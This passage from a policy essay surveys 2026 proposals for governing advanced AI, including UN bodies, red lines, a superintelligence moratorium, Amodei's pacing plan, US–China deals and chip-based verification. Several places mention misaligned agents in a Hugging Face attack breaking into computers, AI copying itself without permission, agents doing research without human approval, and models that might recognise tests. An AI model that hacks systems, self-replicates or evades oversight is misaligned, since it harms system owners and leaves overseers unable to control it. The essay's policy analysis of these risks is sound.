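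The panel makes no recommendations. When a reporter asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine models before release, the co-chairs replied that its job was to supply evidence and that policy advice would politicise the science. Ressa pointed out that companies define their own danger thresholds and that nobody outside the companies verifies them. The panel could do part of the proposed observatory's work, since it will publish regular assessments. But like the observatory, it would see only the data that developers choose to share.

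The Global Dialogue on AI Governance deals with policy. Nearly 4,000 people attended its meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, which was a discussion, not a negotiation. Estonia's co-chair said the aim was to understand differences between countries better, not to eliminate them. In his opening speech, published in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He did not say which systems he meant. The Dialogue covers only civilian AI. It will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

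### Present harms and unequal access

Many governments would object that an AGI treaty is the wrong priority. Bengio said that when he and Ressa met the General Assembly in June, member states asked many questions about the AI divide, the concentration of power and their own sovereignty. The panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Guterres said private investment in AI infrastructure was nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025 and called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison.

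AI is also already causing harm. The panel's report describes AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, deepfakes used against women, and chatbots whose flattery has been linked to severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal. The government of a country with one data centre and no safety institute might reasonably want help with these problems before it negotiates a definition of superintelligence. Guterres devoted most of his speech to such matters. He proposed a child safety pledge for companies and a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and computing power.

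Bengio offered the best reply, although he was discussing inequality, not treaties. He argued that other countries will catch up if AI capabilities level off soon, but will fall further behind if capabilities keep growing exponentially, because the leading countries and companies will gain more economic and military power. A government that cares mainly about inequality therefore has good reason to care how capable the leading models become.

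The objection still matters because developing countries make up most of the General Assembly, and a convention that offered them nothing would struggle to pass. The Kuala Lumpur Declaration demands "an equal voice for the Global South", and its signatories refuse to accept the concentration of power among a few actors (IPU). An agreement between the few countries that build frontier models would be quicker to negotiate, but it would concentrate power in the way the signatories reject.

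### Red lines and a moratorium

A red line forbids a particular action or use, so it can be drawn without defining advanced AI. The Kuala Lumpur Declaration urges governments and companies to agree "rapidly" on red lines but does not suggest any. In September 2025, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which sought an international agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. As of December 2026, no such agreement exists.

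In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This narrow statement is easy to understand and did not require either side to define AGI, since it applies to any AI system, however simple or advanced. But compliance is almost impossible to verify because neither country will let the other inspect its nuclear command system.

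Other candidates are harder to put into words. The drafters of a treaty that forbade AI to copy itself without permission would have to specify whose permission counts and whether a general instruction to finish the job is enough, because engineers routinely let agents start more agents. They would also have to specify what follows a breach. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a treaty that forbade AI to break into other people's computers would have needed terms on whether OpenAI should withdraw the models, pay compensation or only report the incident.

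A moratorium on superintelligence goes much further. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely. The British bill that ControlAI drafted would require the government to seek an international ban.

A moratorium needs the most precise definition, because states would be giving up something they want and would watch each other for cheating. The national bills start from very different definitions, one based on whether an AI could defeat the state and the other on how it compares with people. Negotiators could avoid both by banning large training runs, but this would also ban useful models. Supporters of a moratorium admit that it would sacrifice some of AI's benefits and the United States' lead, and would expose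 companies' secrets to inspectors, but they consider a race to superintelligence worse.

### Pacing the frontier, and China's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI down without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that two developments had changed his mind about speed. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do with greater abilities. He proposed three steps:

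- Each frontier company admits a team of outside evaluators, with access like an employee's, who check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

The first step requires a list of frontier companies but no definition of AGI, and Anthropic committed to it at once. The second requires a measure of progress, so laboratories have been discussing limits based on pretraining loss. The third is the vaguest, and it has to work alongside Amodei’s opposing demand for restrictions on China. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he wanted Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking machines out of China, stop smugglers,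 and prevent Chinese companies from using data centres in other countries.

China's foreign ministry answered within two days. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (The Pioneer, *China rejects Anthropic CEO’s call to curb its AI development*, 2026). The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. These reactions are understandable, because Amodei was asking China to slow down and to stay behind. He thinks a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, but a country needs some benefit from a treaty to sign it.

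At home, the main objection was to the person making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei (2026) partly answers him in a second essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes legislation that would include testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and still wants to keep the export controls.

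In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese officials have presented it mainly as a way to share AI and help developing countries build capacity, so it resembles Guterres's fund more than a nuclear inspectorate. It would need little agreement on definitions, because countries can share a model without first establishing that it is advanced. Xi Jinping has also called for a governance framework among countries of the Global South and promoted China as a pioneer of open-source AI. Open models appeal to governments that want access, but they do less for safety because their weights can't be recalled after release.

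### The American position

The US government has been hostile to global rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. When Amodei called for a slowdown a year later, President Trump replied that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

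Trump has been more willing to make limited deals. During Xi's state visit that month, the two leaders agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), which Amodei describes as a hotline for reporting incidents. This modest step could be valuable if agents from one country broke into the other's power grid and officials had an hour to work out whether it was an attack. The two sides need to agree on which incidents to report, but not on what AGI is.

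The White House added that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". If that usage lasts, an American–Chinese agreement on super intelligence could cover any AI, and negotiators of a real moratorium would need another term.

At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord creates no binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026). The United States has also continued to put pressure on China. Since 19 November, American exporters have needed licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues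 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists export controls, open-source models, China's access to American models and who should attend among the matters to settle in further talks. The United States sent technical experts to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

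### A convention through the G20

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, which makes the G20 the obvious place for it to promote Andy Burnham's four principles and the AI safety convention that the Commons business committee has suggested.

The G20 has some advantages over the UN. Its members include the United States, China, India, the European Union and the African Union, so it has nearly every country with a leading developer and some members that speak for countries without one. Its 21 delegations might agree on a definition that 90 could not agree on in New Delhi. But the G20 works by consensus, has no permanent staff and issues declarations that are not binding. It could start a negotiation and perhaps settle the terms, but states would have to sign a treaty elsewhere. Burnham's principles would also need a great deal of work, because "control at every level" is a sensible aim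 but too vague for an inspector to tell whether a company had broken the rules.

| Proposal | Who would run it | What it needs defined | How anyone could check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN observatory | UN body | Measures of progress | Company reports |
| UN certification | UN body or approved testers | AGI, alignment, deception | Tests that AI can't recognise |
| Framework convention | States, through protocols | Little at first, much more later | Depends on the protocol |
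| Model licensing laws | National regulators | The AI that needs a licence | National inspections |
| Red lines | States | Each forbidden act or use | Incident reports, records, inspections |
| Moratorium | States, probably with an inspectorate | Superintelligence, or a stand-in such as compute | Chip tracking, inspections, intelligence |
| Amodei's pacing plan | Companies first, then governments | Frontier company, rate of progress | Embedded evaluators |
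| China's proposed organisation | Member states | Very little | Few duties to check |
| US–China hotline | The two governments | A reportable incident | Each side's own detection |

### Counting plutonium and counting chips

Advocates of an AI agency often point to the IAEA. Glenn quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the world may need a similar agency to coordinate AI.

The work of IAEA inspectors is largely accounting. A state declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors weigh, sample and seal it and check whether any is missing. The agency assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and plans its inspections to detect the loss of that much.

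AI chips are the nearest equivalent, because frontier training needs thousands of them and few companies can make them. At the UN launch, Ressa said that one Dutch company, ASML, has more than 80% of the market for the machines that print chips, while TSMC dominates advanced manufacturing and Nvidia dominates design. Many governments resent this concentration, but it would make an inspectorate's job much easier. The inspectorate could register chips as they left the factory and then check that they were where their owners said.

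| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to count | Plutonium, enriched uranium | AI chips |
| Amount that matters | Roughly constant | Falls as algorithms improve |
| Finished product | A physical object | A file that anyone can copy |
| Signs visible from outside | Radiation, traces in dust | Heat and electricity use, at large sites |
| What inspectors can't count | Designs and expertise | Algorithms, copies of weights, what a model would do |

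The biggest difference is the amount that matters. If a treaty forbade secret training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, a violator with 10,000 hidden chips could complete a run of that size in 29 days, while one with 1,000 chips would need almost ten months. The run would take about 290,000 chip-days if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the speed used in the earlier cost estimates.

If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a violator could reach the same capability a year later with about 170 chips running for the same ten months, and with 28 the year after that. The treaty's limit would have to fall every year, and inspectors would be looking for ever smaller stores of chips, many of which companies bought before anyone kept a register.

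Advocates of verification reply that inspectors can combine several imperfect methods, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues. One method addresses companies' fear of losing secrets. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the weights and gives the inspectors a short code calculated from each copy. The code reveals nothing useful about the weights, but it would be different if the weights were changed. The inspectors later choose some of the intervals between copies at random, and the developer reruns the training for those intervals in a secure room. If the results match, the chips probably did what the developer declared.

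Inspectors would have to rerun only a small sample of the intervals. If a developer had lied about 5% of them, inspectors who reran 60 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching the lie. The method works only for chips the inspectors know about, and it can't show whether the resulting model is safe.

Embedded evaluators could fill part of that gap. By working in the office and reading internal messages, they could notice that agents were running research without human approval, which counting chips would not reveal. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. But the arrangement depends on the host's cooperation, and it seems unlikely that Washington or Beijing would let the other's evaluators into its leading laboratories soon.

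Advocates also reply that inspection does not have to be perfect. The IAEA had been inspecting Iraq for years when the country's secret weapons programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments responded with a stronger agreement in 1997 that gave inspectors access to more sites and let them look for traces of undeclared work. A treaty on AI could improve in the same way, provided that the first failure were survivable. Iraq had not finished a bomb when its programme was discovered, but a stolen or secretly trained model could spread across the internet before inspectors learned that it existed.

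States also need a reason to let inspectors in. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, countries that gave up nuclear weapons were to get access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI treaty could offer computing power and capable models to countries that accept inspection, which would give governments worried about access a reason to support safety measures. Guterres's fund or China's organisation could provide some of this support. The five recognised nuclear powers also undertook to negotiate disarmament under the non-proliferation treaty. More than 50 years later they still have their weapons, so countries without frontier AI will probably want firmer promises from an AI treaty.
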